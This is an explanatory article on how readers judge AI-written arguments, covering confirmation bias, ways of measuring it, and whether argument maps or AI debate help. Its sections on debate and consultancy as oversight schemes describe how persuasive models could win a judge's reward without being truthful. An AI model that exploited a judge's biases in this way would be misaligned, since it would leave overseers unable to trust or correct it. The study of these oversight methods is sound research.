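# How people judge AI-written arguments, and whether diagrams or debate reduce confirmation bias

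## What readers are asked to judge, and what can bias them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write arguments on request and usually defend their own answers with something that looks like an argument. Readers have to decide how much of it to believe. Psychologists have long studied how readers' existing opinions influence that decision when the author is a person. AI safety researchers became interested in the question because some of their proposals for supervising AI systems depend on people being good judges of what the systems write. Both fields have tried to improve readers' judgment by changing how arguments are presented, for instance by drawing an argument as a diagram or putting the opposing case next to it.

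Suppose a reader opposes a wall along the US-Mexico border. A model writes her an argument that she has no moral ground for objecting to the wall, because a visa requirement keeps people out just as a wall does and she doesn't object to visas. She first reads the argument as a few paragraphs and finds it slippery. Then she sees it as a diagram, with each claim in its own box and lines running from the reasons to the conclusion. She still opposes the wall, but she has to admit that the argument is cleverer than she thought.

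### Rating, verdict and opinion change

Whether the diagram helped her depends on the measure. Her *rating* is how good she thinks the argument is, and it went up. Her *opinion change* is the difference between her support for the wall before and after reading, and it is zero. A *verdict* is an answer that someone can mark right or wrong. Nobody has asked her for one yet, and her view on whether a country should build the wall wouldn't count, because that question has no answer key. But if the model's argument also contained a false figure for illegal crossings and an experimenter asked her whether the figure was true, her reply would be a verdict.

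The example above takes its subject from Cullen and Sharma's *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*. They gave each online participant a human-written argument about the wall, either as prose or as a diagram. This avoids a flaw in the example, where the reader has already thought the argument through once by the time she sees the diagram. Participants rated their support for the wall on a seven-point scale before and after reading, judged how intelligent the argument was, and took a comprehension quiz. The quiz has right answers, but it measures whether people understood the argument, not whether they judged it well.

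Readers' ratings of an argument can differ in either direction from its effect on their opinions. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes an experiment that the psychologist Ziva Kunda published in 1987, in which women who drank a lot of coffee read about research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They rated the research more harshly than men did, and more harshly than women who drank little coffee. Yet they also substantially raised their estimate of their own chance of getting the disease. From the ratings alone, Kunda could reasonably have thought these women were resisting the evidence. Conversely, the border-wall reader may grant that the argument is clever but reasonably stay opposed because of something it leaves out, such as the cost.

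In these experiments, the *judge* is the person who reads the arguments and gives a rating or a verdict. The judge's *prior belief* is their view of the claim before reading. Researchers record it as a stance, a probability or a confidence rating. Some researchers also measure habits of thought, using a questionnaire on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking (*need for cognition*) or the *cognitive reflection test*, a short set of problems that tests whether a person checks an intuitive but wrong answer.

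*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. When calibrated judges say they are 80 per cent sure, they are right about eight times in ten. Researchers also call judges calibrated when they rely on an AI system about as much as its accuracy warrants. *Over-trust* means accepting the system's wrong answers, and *under-trust* means rejecting its correct ones.

### Bias, and reasonable doubt

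Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes, beyond what that belief justifies. Many definitions leave out the last clause. For example, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an inclination to favour information that fits one's beliefs and to undervalue information that doesn't. But the clause is worth keeping because it is sometimes sensible to favour information that fits one's beliefs.

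In an experiment reported in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, by Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), people first rated how true or false they found eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States. They then read one 75-word argument on each topic and rated it from extremely bad to extremely good. They gave higher ratings to arguments whose conclusions they shared. This pattern in the ratings is called the *belief-consistency effect*. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) state in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* that it need not be a sign of irrationality.

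A reader with good grounds for thinking a wall unjust can suspect an argument for it, and mark it down, without being biased. In the same way, someone who reads a tidy proof that one equals two will conclude that a step is wrong before finding the step. Continued disagreement doesn't prove that somebody refused to listen, either. Suppose one reader gives a factual claim a 10 per cent chance of being true and another gives it 60 per cent. If both respond to a piece of evidence by doubling the odds, they finish at about 18 and 75 per cent, still far apart even though they treated the evidence identically.

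Readers can also show *automation bias*, which means relying on a machine's output and giving too little attention to evidence against it. Recchia and colleagues think people who evaluate AI systems are especially prone to it, because someone paid to check a powerful model will tend to assume the model is good at most things.

The false figure for illegal crossings supports the wall, so confirmation bias inclines a reader who opposes the wall to reject it. Automation bias inclines her to accept it, because it comes from a model she believes is good with numbers. If confirmation bias is stronger, she reaches the correct verdict for a poor reason, and she would have rejected a true figure for the same reason. For a reader who supports the wall, both biases favour accepting the false figure. An experimenter can therefore learn very little about bias from one correct verdict. Telling the two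 biases apart requires both true and false claims, and judges on both sides of the issue.

Her higher rating for the diagram is just as hard to interpret. Perhaps the layout let her follow an argument that she had been too irritated to follow in prose, or perhaps boxes and arrows look rigorous to her. Testing a badly reasoned argument in both formats would help to decide between these explanations. If she also rates that argument higher as a diagram, she is responding to how the diagram looks.

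### The materials

The simplest thing readers can be asked to judge is a single argument, a text that supports one conclusion. A *rationale* is a language model's explanation of its answer. It resembles an argument, but readers tend to treat it as an account of how the model reached the answer, and it may describe that process poorly even when every sentence in it is true.

An *argument map* is a diagram that puts each claim in a box and uses lines or grouping to show which claims support or oppose which. It can map a human essay, as Cullen and Sharma's did, or a rationale. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maps rationales automatically. A model arranges the reasoning into premises, intermediate conclusions and a final conclusion, with links for support and objection. It then shortens the text in each box, where possible, to a subject, a verb and an object.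 In a puzzle about when a person could have visited a park, one box reads roughly "5am–6am, walking toward, Statue of Liberty", and the full sentence appears when the user points at it. The system generates the prose version from the same map, so readers of either format see the same reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a graph could make flawed reasoning look more credible than it is.

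In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which describes a game where both systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making statements. A human then reads the whole exchange and picks the winner. In this original version, each system chooses its own answer, and the two may even choose the same one. For the experiments in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) instead assigned the answers, so that one side always had to defend a wrong one, and let the judge speak to the debaters between turns.

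They also introduced the usual comparison, *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The experimenters assign that answer too, and it is wrong half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant will score 50 per cent. Most users of AI have an easier task, because the model defends the answer it favours and is usually right. Researchers call this arrangement *open consultancy*. Recchia and colleagues used it with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75 per cent of their questions correctly, so the same trusting judge would score 75 per cent.

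In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), judges assessed statements about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Each judge first answered true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds of debate or consultancy followed. In each round of a debate, both debaters took a turn, and then the judge could ask questions or request clarification. In a consultancy, a single adviser made a case, answered the judge's questions and closed with final evidence. The judge then answered again, gave a new confidence rating and justified the answer in writing. A session took about eleven minutes. Experts had checked the statements' labels against scientific articles, so the researchers could measure accuracy, opinion change and calibration separately from the same records.

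### Persuasive models and the judges that debate needs

Models have become better at changing opinions than professional persuaders. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and elsewhere posted a preprint called *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* in June 2026, and have since revised and renamed it. The later version, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments in which persuaders tried to change the opinions of 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or a machine.

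The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had an average of eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a control chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could keep a £1 bonus or donate from it, and an AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect.

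These results measure opinion change, which doesn't show that the people who moved were judging well. The topics were policies, so there were no correct answers to check their judgments against. A large shift could mean that people learned something or that the volume of text wore them down. Some of the evidence supports the second explanation. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems lost their lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

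More worrying, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This figure is still not reassuring, though it is rough, because an automated system checked the claims and people gave an overall impression of their partner instead of judging each claim.

The quality of the judging is critical in AI debate because the judge's decision is also a training signal. Irving, Christiano and Amodei meant debate mainly as a way to train systems; once in use, a system can give its answer without a debate. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), the human approves one answer, and the system that produced it receives the reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether hearing a critic helps a weaker judge reward a stronger model's answers correctly.

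One of the 2019 paper's sample debate questions is which of two immigration policies does more good for society. If the border-wall reader judged that debate and voted against the wall whatever anyone said, the system defending the wall would lose however good its argument was, and neither system would have a reason to argue better. If the systems could choose their own answers, training would teach both to argue against the wall because she opposes it.

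The case for debate depends on a claim by Irving, Christiano and Amodei that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. If that holds, each system does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent would expose anything else. But a refutation exposes a lie only if the judge follows it and gives it weight. According to Recchia and colleagues, debate requires truthful arguments to have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge. Their ideal judge starts out neutral and doesn't know which answer the model favours, but they doubt that real evaluators will often be in that position.

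Being willing to change one's mind is not enough for accurate judgment either. People in the persuasion experiments readily shifted their views, but inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with those shifts as accurate ones. They faced one persuader at a time, however, whereas a debate adds an opponent who can write just as fast. Experiments on whether adding an opponent makes people's verdicts more accurate have given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges became more accurate after debates, while Recchia and colleagues found no overall gain from showing people arguments for both answers.

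The scheme can be useful even if judges sometimes make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person questioning a single model, and its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and, separately, on how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Michael and colleagues think debate would remain useful with judges who can't settle some questions, provided those judges are well calibrated, or at least not confidently wrong in ways a debater could exploit.

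## Measuring confirmation bias in judgements of arguments

Most experiments on how people judge arguments collect ratings. The simplest measure of bias in these ratings is the difference between the mean rating an argument gets from people who support its conclusion and the mean rating it gets from people who oppose it. To test whether a format reduces bias, researchers show the same argument in another format and compare the two differences.

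### Comparing the gap between formats

Suppose readers rate an argument for a border wall from 0 to 100. Half of them see it as prose and half as a diagram, with these invented results:

| Format | Supporters' mean | Opponents' mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Diagram | 75 | 60 | 15 |

The diagram raised supporters' ratings by 5 points and opponents' by 20, so the gap between them fell from 30 points to 15. Statisticians call this an *interaction* between format and prior opinion, because the format's effect depends on the reader's prior opinion. If the diagram had raised both groups' ratings by 10 points, the gap would still be 30. A study that reports only higher ratings for diagrams therefore hasn't tested whether diagrams reduce bias.

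Testing each gap separately is also a mistake. A gap of 12 points with a standard error of 5 is statistically significant, and a gap of 8 with the same standard error isn't. But the difference between them is only 4 points, with a standard error of about 7, which is no evidence that anything changed.

Even a real interaction can be misleading. The gap would also have fallen to 15 if supporters had dropped to 55 and opponents had stayed at 40, even though opponents would have been no more receptive to the argument. The gap can also shrink because ratings reach the end of the scale. Suppose supporters average 5.5 and opponents 3.5 on a six-point scale, and a diagram makes everyone like the argument one point more. Opponents rise to 4.5, but supporters can't go past 6, so the gap falls from 2 to 1.5 without any change in bias. Readers need all four means to spot these problems.

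Supporters of the wall may also just be more generous raters than opponents. Researchers can check this by including an argument against the wall. If supporters rate the argument for it 30 points higher than opponents do, and the argument against it 20 points lower, then belief accounts for a 25-point difference on each argument, and generosity adds 5 points to supporters' ratings of both.

Readers' attitudes can affect their ratings of favourable and unfavourable arguments differently, though. Jirschitzka, Kimmerle and Cress (2016), in *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias*, had people rate three arguments for and three against online university courses, and did the same for learning on mobile devices. Readers' attitudes affected their ratings of all the favourable arguments, most strongly the extreme ones. The unfavourable arguments showed no such regular pattern. A study comparing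 two formats should therefore use the same arguments in both and report the results for each side separately.

Jirschitzka and colleagues also object to sorting readers into two camps, because attitudes come in degrees. Researchers can instead record how strongly each reader agrees with the claim and calculate how much ratings rise with each step of agreement. This slope replaces the gap between the camps as the measure of bias, and the test is whether it is flatter in one format than in the other.

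### How large the effect is

The psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann compared the effects of belief and argument quality in three experiments, published in *Cognition* and described in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025). Participants, recruited through the website Prolific, each saw arguments on eight of ten political topics. Good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence, for example that the gun homicide rate in the United States is 25 times the average of 22 comparable countries. Bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Before the first two experiments, the researchers had 49 people, mostly Democrats, compare the good and bad versions side by side to check that the good ones seemed better.

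In the first experiment, people stated their beliefs and then rated the arguments. They rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but agreement with the conclusion affected their ratings roughly three times as much as the quality of the argument did. Stating their beliefs first may have suggested to them that beliefs were supposed to count, so in the second experiment half the participants rated the arguments first. The results were the same.

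The third experiment, which had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, included a check for confirmation bias. Some of the bad arguments were inconsistent, with part of their evidence supporting the conclusion and part opposing it. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Readers on each side gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own leaning.

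This rules out an objection to most such experiments, that the two sides' arguments contain different evidence and one side's may be better. It doesn't quite prove that readers were irrational. Someone who thinks a woman's control over her body outweighs everything else can reasonably feel that mixed evidence fits "abortion should be legal" better than its opposite. But Deans-Browne told Hedrih that these arguments made little sense if you read them carefully, and a reader who noticed that would presumably have rated both versions lower.

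The figure of three depends on which arguments and which people are compared. In their 2024 experiment, Deans-Browne and colleagues analysed 152 Americans' ratings of good arguments, inconsistent ones and ones that relied on an authority. One authority-based argument defended legal abortion mainly by pointing out that President Biden supported it. Each step up the seven-point belief scale raised ratings by about a third of a point on a six-point scale, which made a difference of 1.95 points between the two ends of the belief scale. Good arguments scored 1.45 points higher than authority-based ones, but only 0.79 higher than inconsistent ones. The effect of belief was therefore about a third larger than the effect of quality in the first comparison and about two and a half times as large in the second. The ratio would change again if the researchers had written worse arguments. It also compares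 the most convinced believers with the most convinced disbelievers, whereas two people one step apart on the belief scale would give similar ratings.

Confirmation bias in judgements of arguments is robust. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found it again with arguments about immigration, in two experiments with 840 adults in the United Kingdom.

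Interactions between belief and argument quality are less robust, and finding one can depend on the statistical analysis. In the 2024 experiment, belief had much the same effect on ratings of all three kinds of argument. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, a 2023 conference paper by Deans-Browne and Singmann, reported no interaction when the ratings of good and bad arguments were treated as points on a continuous scale. But when each rating was reduced to "strong" or "weak" and analysed with a method designed for yes-or-no judgements, people told good arguments from bad ones better when they believed the claim more strongly. The same could happen in a study of diagrams, so researchers should choose their analysis before they see the data.

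### What an unbiased reader would do

Suppose a source either always tells the truth or is no better than a coin flip, and readers consider these equally likely. The source asserts a claim, H. One reader gave H a probability of 0.9 beforehand and another gave it 0.1. How reliable should each of them now think the source is?

A fully reliable source asserts H exactly when H is true, so the first reader, who gave H a probability of 0.9, expected a reliable source to assert it with probability 0.9. A coin-flip source asserts it with probability 0.5. Since both kinds of source were equally likely to begin with, the probability that the source is reliable, now that it has asserted H, is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. For the sceptical reader it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17. If they rated the source's reliability out of 100, their ratings would differ by nearly 50 points even though both had reasoned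 perfectly.

The sceptic has not ignored the evidence either. If H is true, a reliable source is certain to assert it and a coin-flip source does so half the time, so the average probability of the assertion is 0.75. If H is false, only a coin-flip source could assert it, and the average is 0.25. The assertion is three times as likely if H is true, so both readers should triple their odds. The believer's probability for H rises from 0.9 to 0.96 and the sceptic's from 0.1 to 0.25. Both give the statement the same weight, even though they disagree sharply about the source.

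The calculation also shows how a format could narrow the gap without reducing any bias. Suppose a diagram looks so rigorous that readers start out 90 per cent sure its author is reliable, instead of 50 per cent. The believer's rating becomes 94 and the sceptic's 64, so the gap shrinks to 30 points. An experimenter who looked only at the gap would conclude that the diagram had reduced bias, but neither reader was biased to begin with. If the author is no more reliable than before, both readers now trust the diagram too much, and the sceptic's belief in H rises from 0.1 to 0.68 when it should have risen only to 0.25.

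Unlike a bare assertion, an argument has steps that readers can check. A reader who can check every step has little need to rely on their prior beliefs about the conclusion. The calculation therefore applies best to the parts a reader can't check, such as an unsourced statistic in an AI-written paragraph.

### Prior knowledge or motivated defence

*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes two explanations of the belief-consistency effect. Readers may be using prior knowledge sensibly, or they may be protecting a belief because it makes them feel good about themselves or is part of their social identity.

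The best-known statement of the second view is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They showed two invented studies to 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. The first study suggested that executions deter murder, and the second suggested that they don't. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the first study 3.2 points more convincing than the second, while opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. After reading both, each side reported that its original view had grown stronger. Lord and colleagues concluded that people accept confirming evidence at face value and examine disconfirming evidence critically.

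Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, argued that people polarize when they move from a moderate position to an extreme one, but not when they begin neutral and settle on a moderate view. They found that people do polarize in this sense after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found a similar gap in ratings among people trained to evaluate evidence. Advanced science students, and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy, rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with them. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. A rational reader's ratings would also show this, since a source that contradicts something you are nearly sure of is more suspicious than one that contradicts a hunch. Little and Nunnari (2025),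 in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, credit Koehler as an early source for the point that people with different beliefs should respond differently to the same information.

To separate the explanations, Little and Nunnari looked at the order in which people learn things. A rational reader's final log-odds (the logarithm of the odds on a claim) are the starting log-odds plus a number for each piece of evidence, so she reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in. The order does affect a partisan who is defending her party, because she can only dismiss an argument on her party's behalf if she already knows where the party stands.

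Researchers asked 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans how likely they would be to vote for each of six real ballot propositions. Each proposition had supporters and opponents among politicians from both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present it as a Democratic cause or a Republican one. Participants saw this information either before or after a short reason for or against the proposition.

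In Little and Nunnari's experiment, as usual, people rated reasons that matched their initial leaning higher, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Motivated reasoning should also have made endorsements from their own party more influential when they came first, but they had no more influence then than when they came later. From the ratings alone, Little and Nunnari could have reported motivated reasoning, which their sharper test did not find.

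The result was different in their second experiment, where they told people which side of a proposition to argue. If people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. If they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Asking participants to defend their opinion before they read may therefore create some of the bias that an experiment is meant to measure.

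The order test can detect a motive that arises during the experiment, such as when people learn that their party backs a proposal, but not one they already had. Someone who has wanted a border wall for ten years will be influenced by that desire whichever order the information comes in.

The evidence for motivated reasoning is stronger in *Of preferences and priors*, which reports four studies with 4,010 participants. Some people judged the quality of politically relevant research before they knew whether its results suited them, and their ratings served as an impartial benchmark for people who did know. What partisans wanted to be true and what they already believed each independently pulled their ratings away from the benchmark. As in the source example, the effect of belief might be rational, because a surprising result is a reason to doubt the research behind it. The effect of wanting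 is harder to justify, but it could be partly an illusion if the researchers measured beliefs imprecisely, because people who want something to be true usually also believe it a little more than a single survey question can capture.

*Reasoning about climate change* (2023) gives less support to motivated reasoning. If people use careful thinking to defend what they want to believe, more time to think should increase their bias. The experiment found no evidence that uniquely supported this idea. More thought affected judgments of arguments against climate change as expected if people were checking those arguments against their existing beliefs. It had no significant effect on judgments of arguments for climate change.

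Memory could be a more innocent cause of this bias, because an argument you agree with might bring similar facts to mind and so seem better supported than it is. If so, people should be especially likely to "remember" statements they agree with that the argument never contained. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* reports a surprise memory test of this idea with 112 people. Their beliefs affected their ratings as usual, but had no consistent effect on what they remembered.

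Both explanations are probably true of some readers some of the time. This makes formats hard to compare, because a format might narrow the gap by weakening a motive or by discouraging a sensible use of prior knowledge.

Making a text easier to understand can widen the gap between how people judge claims they agree with and claims they don't. Scharrer and colleagues gave texts that were either easy or hard to understand to 43 German students who strongly believed that humans are causing climate change. Easier wording made a difference only when the text's claim agreed with the students' beliefs. A clearer layout could plausibly have the same effect.

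### Measuring changes in belief

The two readers in the earlier example rated the source very differently, but both tripled their odds on the claim. To detect this, an experimenter has to ask for a probability before and after reading, convert both to odds, and divide the final odds by the initial odds. Percentage points would make it look as if the sceptic gave the statement more weight, because the sceptic gained 15 points and the believer only 6.

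If supporters instead tripled their odds and opponents raised theirs by only a fifth, that would look like bias, but opponents might know something about the topic that makes the argument weak. Little and Nunnari point out that researchers can't say whether someone updated correctly without knowing how strong the evidence should have been for that person.

One solution is to use evidence of known strength. Little and Nunnari describe an experiment that Thaler published in 2024. He asked people to estimate a quantity by choosing a number that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. He then gave them a message, which might or might not be reliable, saying that the truth was higher or lower than their estimate. Because their prior was 0.5 for each direction, the source calculation gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) for either message, so nobody had a good reason to trust one more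 than the other. People still tended to trust the messages they wanted to hear. This is a clean demonstration of motivated reasoning, but few real arguments come with a known probability of being right. When claims have right answers, researchers can also count how often people over-trust or under-trust what they read.

Another approach needs no answer key. If you know that tomorrow's evidence will make you more confident, you should be more confident today. A rational person's expected future belief therefore equals their present one, which mathematicians call the martingale property. The believer in the source example satisfies it. She expects the source to assert H with probability 0.7, which would raise her belief in H to 0.96, and to deny it with probability 0.3, which would lower it to 0.75. The weighted average is 0.9, the same as her current belief.

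He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test for language models. They give a model many questions and record its belief at the beginning of its reasoning and at the end, as a number from 0 to 1. Then they fit a straight line:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief

The slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. It should be zero if the model's initial belief doesn't predict which way that belief will move. A positive slope means that the model tends to move further in the direction it already favoured, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. For instance, if β₁ is 0.1 and β₀ is −0.05, a model that began at 0.9 would typically end at 0.94, and one that began at 0.1 would typically end at 0.06.

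A second model reads what the first model wrote and assigns numbers to the beliefs expressed there. He and colleagues tested forecasting questions, posts from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. The models either reasoned alone or debated a copy of themselves. Entrenchment was common across models and topics. Where right answers existed, higher scores went with lower accuracy, which is some evidence that the score measures a real fault.

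In an argument experiment with human readers, the experimenter chooses the evidence, so even rational readers can produce a nonzero slope. If everyone hears the source assert H, the rational believer's confidence in H rises by 0.06 and the rational sceptic's by 0.15, giving a fitted slope of about −0.11. The slope is the same if the experimenter has the source assert H to half the readers and deny it to the rest, regardless of whether H is true. A slope of zero in either design would therefore mean that readers were somewhat entrenched.

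Careless answers also lower the slope. Someone who types 90 when they meant 80 will probably give a lower number next time, even if they read nothing in between. Random assignment helps because, if readers of prose and readers of diagrams are equally careless, their carelessness doesn't much affect the difference between their slopes. A diagram that makes the author look more reliable would still change the slope of a perfectly rational reader, so researchers should measure trust in the author separately.

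### How many people a study needs

Comparing gaps takes far more people than comparing formats, because the result depends on four uncertain averages. If each of the four groups has n people, and their ratings have a standard deviation of s, then each group's mean has a variance of s²/n. The difference between the gaps adds and subtracts four such means, so its variance is 4s²/n and its standard error is 2s/√n.

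A study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level if the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. If the format narrows the gap by 0.3s, then 0.3s = 2.8 × 2s/√n, so n is about 350 per group, or 1,400 people across the four groups. Detecting an overall difference of 0.3s between prose and diagram, regardless of what people believe, would take only about 350 people in total.

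In the invented border-wall results, a standard deviation (s) of 20 points would be realistic, so 0.3s is 6 points, or a fifth of the original gap. With 50 people in each group, the standard error is 5.7 points, and the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reduction of about 16 points, more than half the gap. If it found no change, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −11 to 11, so the diagram might still have removed a third of the bias. Many studies that report "no interaction" are similarly imprecise, so their results don't show that the format doesn't work.

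The figure of 1,400 is also based on equal numbers of supporters and opponents, which online samples rarely provide. If only one participant in five supports the wall, the two small groups of supporters make the result much noisier, and the study needs nearly 2,200 people for the same precision. It is usually cheaper to recruit people by opinion so that the two sides are equal in number.

Researchers need fewer participants if each person rates some arguments as prose and others as diagrams. If people's ratings in the two formats have a correlation of 0.5, about 350 people are enough, although participants who see both formats may guess what the experiment is about. A study also needs several arguments to show whether its result holds for other arguments. Recruiting more people for a study like Cullen and Sharma's, which used a single argument about a wall, would only make the result for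 that argument more precise.

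## What the judge brings: beliefs, values and thinking habits

Two people can both rate their support for a border wall at 2 on a seven-point scale and still react differently to the same argument. One thinks a wall would be cruel and would oppose it even if it worked, while the other has no objection to walls in principle but expects people to get around this one. Good evidence that the wall would stop illegal crossings should persuade the second person but hardly affect the first. An experimenter who knew only their ratings might conclude that the second was open-minded and the first biased.

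Researchers need to ask people how confident they are as well as where they stand, because the middle of a support scale can mean "I have no idea" or "I have thought about this for years and it's a tie". Someone with no idea has good reason to change their answer after reading one argument, much more than someone who has weighed the matter for years.

Studies also need separate questions to measure knowledge. In *More than true or false*, Abendroth and Richter (2026) define a belief as a position on whether something is true, which may lack solid support, and knowledge as in principle true and justified. They asked people whether 56 claims about 14 scientific controversies were true. One false claim about biofuels was that German biomass could already meet all of Germany's demand for fuel. People made more mistakes on false claims that fitted their beliefs.

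In their last experiment, with 226 people, Abendroth and Richter also measured what participants knew about each claim, and the pattern of mistakes remained after they took this into account. Ignorance alone could produce such a pattern. A supporter of biofuels who doesn't know how much biomass Germany produces can only guess, and will probably guess in favour. Researchers therefore need to measure knowledge to tell whether a judge could have known better.

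Abendroth and Richter also used a task that didn't ask about truth. People took longer to answer "yes" after a false claim that contradicted their beliefs, but when a claim fitted their beliefs, whether it was true or false made no significant difference to their speed. Beliefs apparently influence readers before they decide to evaluate a claim, so telling them to be objective probably won't remove that influence.

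The timing of the questions also matters. Little and Nunnari's second experiment suggests that people read differently when they know which side they must defend. A long questionnaire about border walls just before an argument about them could have a similar effect. Researchers can avoid this by asking about the topic in an earlier session or by hiding it among several other topics.

### Values

Moral and political values are broader than opinions. Someone who cares a great deal about order and someone who cares a great deal about fairness will probably find different arguments for a policy appealing, even if neither has thought about that policy before. *Differential Bias* (Palomino, Potthast and colleagues, 2022) describes a measure that Diana and colleagues (2019, 2020) developed for teachers of argument evaluation. It uses how well a student's values match those in a political argument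 to predict whether confirmation bias affects the student's rating of the argument's strength.

Asking readers about their values is useful because two arguments for the same conclusion can appeal to different values. One argument for the wall might appeal to respect for the law, and another to the wages of low-paid workers. A reader's stance on the wall doesn't change between the two, so it can't predict which one she will rate higher. If an experimenter shows the law argument as prose and the wages argument as a diagram, a difference in her ratings may come from her values rather than the format. Questions about values also don't need to mention the topic, so they are less likely to put readers on guard.

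A match between values and ratings doesn't prove bias, though. To show that values distort judgement, researchers need a task with a right answer.

Research on *motivated numeracy* uses such a task. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave Americans a small table of invented results from a skin-cream trial. In one version, 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream got better, as did 107 of the 128 who didn't. The recovery rate was 75 per cent with the cream and 84 per cent without it, so the correct answer is that users did worse, but the larger number of recoveries among users tempts people to say that the cream works. Others saw the same kind of table with results from a gun-control policy. Liberals and conservatives did equally well on the skin cream. On gun control they tended to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between the two sides was widest among people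 who were good with numbers.

In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 746 people, most of them British. They replaced gun control with a stricter entry policy for immigrants, which either raised or lowered radicalisation in the invented data. They also replaced the left-right scale with two scales of values, one from support for hierarchy to support for equality, and the other from individualism to a preference for group solidarity.

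Forty-three per cent of people read the table correctly, which is worse than guessing between the two answers. Participants who favoured equality and solidarity generally did better. When the data showed that strict entry rules had reduced radicalisation, however, they became less likely to answer correctly, while people who favoured hierarchy and individualism became more likely to. Values therefore affected verdicts as well as ratings, though the statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.03 on one scale and 0.04 on the other, from the same participants).

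Connor and colleagues did not find that this gap was wider among people who were good with numbers. They ran out of money before recruiting the 1,600 participants they had planned, so they could have missed a real difference, although they note that the result was far from significant. People who favoured equality also scored higher on the numeracy test, which makes the effects of values and skill harder to separate.

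Their questionnaires covered values and numeracy, but not what people already believed about border policy, so the results may have a more innocent explanation. A participant who misreads the table and gets an answer that contradicts everything she has heard about border controls has a good reason to check her arithmetic. If she had expected that wrong answer, she would have had no such reason and would have moved on. In that case, her values would predict her mistakes only because they are correlated with her beliefs.

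*Reasoning about climate change* reports a pilot study in which Democrats and Republicans disagreed more in their ratings of climate arguments if they scored high on the cognitive reflection test. This pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for what each person already believed about climate change, so the high scorers may not have been defending their party. In the main experiments, party and belief were only moderately correlated (r = 0.34 and 0.44), and most participants in both parties accepted that humans are changing the climate. Using party membership as a stand-in for belief will therefore misclassify many people.

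### Thinking habits

Psychologists disagree about what careful thinking does to bias. On the *classical reasoning* account, people who think more carefully judge better whichever side they are on. On the *motivated sophistication* account, these people are just better at finding faults in arguments they dislike and excuses for those they like.

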